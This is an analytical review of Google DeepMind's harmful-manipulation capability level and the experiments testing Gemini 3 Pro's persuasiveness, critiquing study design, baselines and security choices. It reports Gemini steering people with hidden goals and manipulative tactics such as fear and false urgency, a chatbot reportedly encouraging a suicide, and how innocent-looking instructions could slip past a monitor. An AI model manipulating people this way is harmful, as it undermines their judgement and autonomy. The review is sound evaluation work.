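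This choice leaves some harms out or makes them hard to count. The company includes "democratic degradation" among possible outcomes, but if millions of people gradually became worse at judging political claims, nobody could trace much of that to particular conversations with a model.

The focus on misuse also excludes harm that nobody intends. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. Nobody appears to have set up the chatbot to do this. Because misuse requires a threat actor, this domain would not cover a model that did the same to many people without anyone intending it.

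The company concentrated its search for severe outcomes on high-risk settings that its own experts judged "least remote", presumably those where severe harm seemed least far-fetched. The Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't list the candidate settings or explain how the experts compared them. The least remote setting could still be remote, so this judgement shows where the company looked first but little about how likely the harm is.

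El-Sayed and colleagues named politics, law and finance as especially sensitive, along with the use of AI as an assistant or companion. The company's later experiments cover politics, finance and health. Companion chatbots seem the most important omission, because their users may talk to them for months and come to trust them, which gives several of the six mechanisms time to work. The experiments also test ordinary members of the public, whereas someone who wanted to start a war might need to manipulate only one general.

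### The experiments with people

To assess Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran a study with 610 people in the UK, recruited online. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The company told the chatbot to persuade people of a particular position and described manipulative techniques it could use. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and then had a chance to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

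The company compared the groups using odds ratios. If 20 out of 100 people sign a petition after reading the cards, the odds of signing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33 out of 100 sign after talking to the chatbot, the odds are 33 to 67, or about 0.49. The odds ratio is then about 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot made no difference.

A much larger set of experiments followed in March 2026. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one in each of three countries on each of three topics. The studies had 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

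In the public policy studies, participants considered a national policy, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. Afterwards they could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus of about $3 to support a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a further $1 bonus on their strategy. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but more likely to cause side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

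For each topic, the researchers randomly divided people into three roughly equal groups. One group read cards. The other two talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, and the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal of moving people in both groups towards one option. For the "explicit steering" group, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. For the "non-explicit steering" group, they added only an instruction not to deceive people or make up information. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compared Gemini with another biased source.

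The table lists the statistically significant differences. "Firmer belief" means people became surer of a view that the model or cards supported, and "switched sides" means they crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale.

| Topic | Firmer belief | Switched sides | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both Gemini groups above cards | Both Gemini groups above cards | Both Gemini groups above cards | No significant difference |
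| Finance | Explicit steering highest, cards lowest | Both Gemini groups above cards | No significant difference | Both Gemini groups above cards |
| Health | Non-explicit steering below cards | Explicit steering above both other groups | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Gemini therefore changed both beliefs and behaviour, the two things the CCL mentions, in politics and finance, but only beliefs in health. Statistical significance shows only that an effect is unlikely to be chance, not that it is "substantial", and the acts involved were small.

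The weak result for health may have explanations other than people being harder to manipulate about their health. The health cards were reviews by other users, and Akbulut and colleagues found them unusually persuasive, which left Gemini less room to do better. The researchers also suggest that safety training made Gemini duller on health, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic.

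The researchers suggest that the conversations about finance may simply have helped people understand a technical choice, in which case part of the effect was teaching. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. They also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a model's persuasive power came mainly from the amount of factual information it gave. A model could become extremely persuasive in that way, and a dishonest person could exploit it by having it present only the facts that suited them. It is unclear whether the CCL, which refers to "manipulative capabilities", would cover such a model. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) used the broader term "persuasiveness" to describe the new category.

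### Tactics, countries and the missing human persuader

The researchers also used a language model to search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The two groups still changed their minds on public policy about equally often.

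Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

These findings are a better reason for the Framework to measure outcomes than the one given in the Gemini 3 Pro report. El-Sayed and colleagues had expected process harm to lead to bad outcomes, but the number of manipulative tactics a model used did not reliably predict its success. A warning system based on counting tactics could therefore flag an ineffective model and miss an effective one.

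Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, Indian participants were more willing to act on public policy and health, but their beliefs were less likely to become firmer. When Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL, its published evidence on whether the model could change minds came only from the UK. Akbulut and colleagues now warn against generalising from one country to others.

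The cards are a questionable baseline. The CCL compares a model with a world without generative AI, where canvassers, salespeople and con artists still persuade people through conversation. If Gemini does better than a set of cards, it may be because conversation is more persuasive than reading. A fourth group that talked to a paid human persuader would come closer to the Framework's comparison. Akbulut and colleagues cite other research in which models were more persuasive than paid people and political consultants, so Gemini might do well there too. Gemini would also be far cheaper than human persuaders to run in a million conversations at once.

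Researchers can't ethically measure severe harm directly, because the experiment would have to cause it. The company still has to judge what a result such as a $3 donation implies about an election or a financial panic. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which announced the studies, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has released the materials so that others can repeat the work. It is also looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs, and it plans to study audio, video, images and models that can act by themselves.

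### Results for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

In the 610-person study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both did better than the flashcards on most measures. The company found no significant difference between the two models and wrote that the results "did not near alert thresholds". It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL.

A study of this size could easily miss a moderate improvement. Suppose 210 people talked to each model and 30% of them changed their minds after talking to the older one. The newer model would have to change the minds of about 43% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison with an older model is also weak evidence of how close the newer one is to the CCL. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the CCL, a newer model that was no better would be close to it too. The newer model's distance from the alert threshold is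 more relevant, but the company hasn't published that threshold.

In automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no sign that the tactics made the model more effective and said it would keep monitoring them.

Outside testers gave the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The test mainly measured what the model was willing to write. A skilled manipulator would avoid anything overtly harmful, so the result is only weak evidence about manipulation.

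The assessment for Gemini 4 Argon is much longer. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report devotes about 11 pages to the manipulation CCL, compared with about five for the CBRN CCL and two for the cyber CCL. The report's chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyber attack and CBRN but none on manipulation. That omission is consistent with a finding that Argon was below the manipulation CCL, but it doesn't establish that there was such a finding. Manipulation has no Tracked Capability Level, so there was no lower threshold for Argon to reach.

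### Whether slow harm justifies modest security

Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for the weights of a model at this CCL, up from level 2 in version 3.0. It sees no need for a higher level because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and expects society to be able to defend itself.

Slow harm gives people time to respond only if they notice it. Ransomware attackers must announce themselves to get paid, but manipulation works best on people who don't realise it is happening. If someone stole the model's weights and ran it on their own computers, Google would have no record of the conversations.

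Manipulation can do harm slowly or quickly. A loss of trust in public institutions might take years, and a country might recover from it. But if a false belief spreads in the last week of an election campaign, a correction a month later won't change the result. In the finance studies, a single conversation changed how people divided their money.

The Framework doesn't specify which social defences the company has in mind. They might include fact-checking, public education and the removal of fake accounts, but none of the published experiments tested a defence. Researchers could test one fairly easily with the materials the company has released, by warning half the participants that the chatbot has a hidden goal and seeing whether the warning protects them. If the warning removed most of the effect, the company's argument would be much stronger.

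Other arguments for modest security are stronger. A thief with a persuasive model still needs an audience, and getting a million people to talk to it would take advertising, a popular app or many fake accounts. Social networks and app stores could block some of these. The stolen model might also be little better than one anybody can download. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's size wasn't one of the main sources of its persuasive power, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no clear gain in persuasion over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A thief might therefore gain less from a leading model here than in cyber attack, where newer models have clearly been more capable.

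However, a manipulator may not need to steal anything. In the public policy studies, Gemini was about as persuasive when given only a goal as when told to manipulate people. A customer could give it an innocent-looking instruction to promote a product or policy, and a monitor that searched for requests to manipulate people wouldn't flag it. Tight security wouldn't help, so the company would have to look at what customers were using the model to promote, and to whom.

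### Why the company added the domain in 2025

Google DeepMind says it added the new CCL because of its own research, but that doesn't fully explain the timing. El-Sayed and colleagues published their paper in April 2024, a month before the first Framework and ten months before version 2.0, and neither version lists manipulation as a domain. The company may have waited until it could test for manipulation. By November 2025 it had results from human participants for two Gemini models, so the method was probably well developed when version 3.0 came out.

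European regulation may also have played a part. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), dated 10 July, applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for dangers from the most advanced models. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires these companies always to assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google, which the European Commission lists as a signatory, announced at the end of July that it would sign the code, and Version 3.0 came out less than two months later.

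Several details suggest that the code influenced Google's choice of domains, though Google hasn't said so. The company had earlier written of "persuasion and manipulation", but it later used the code's exact term, "harmful manipulation". In version 3.0's section on future updates, it promised to check whether the Framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", a phrase it replaced in version 3.1. The Gemini 4 Argon report also has the heading "Loss of Control", which is one of the code's four categories but differs from the Framework's own name for that domain.

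xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A shared source is a simpler explanation for this overlap than two competitors choosing the same four risks independently. In April 2025, before the code came out, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, so developers weren't all moving towards covering manipulation.

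However, Google DeepMind had named persuasion and manipulation as a testing priority in October 2023, long before the code existed. Its research already had some connection to European law, since El-Sayed and colleagues quoted the EU's proposed ban on certain manipulative AI systems. The company's research probably supplied the content of the new domain, while the code gave it a reason to act in 2025. If the code determined the timing, the addition is weaker evidence that Google DeepMind had come to see manipulation as more dangerous than it did in February.
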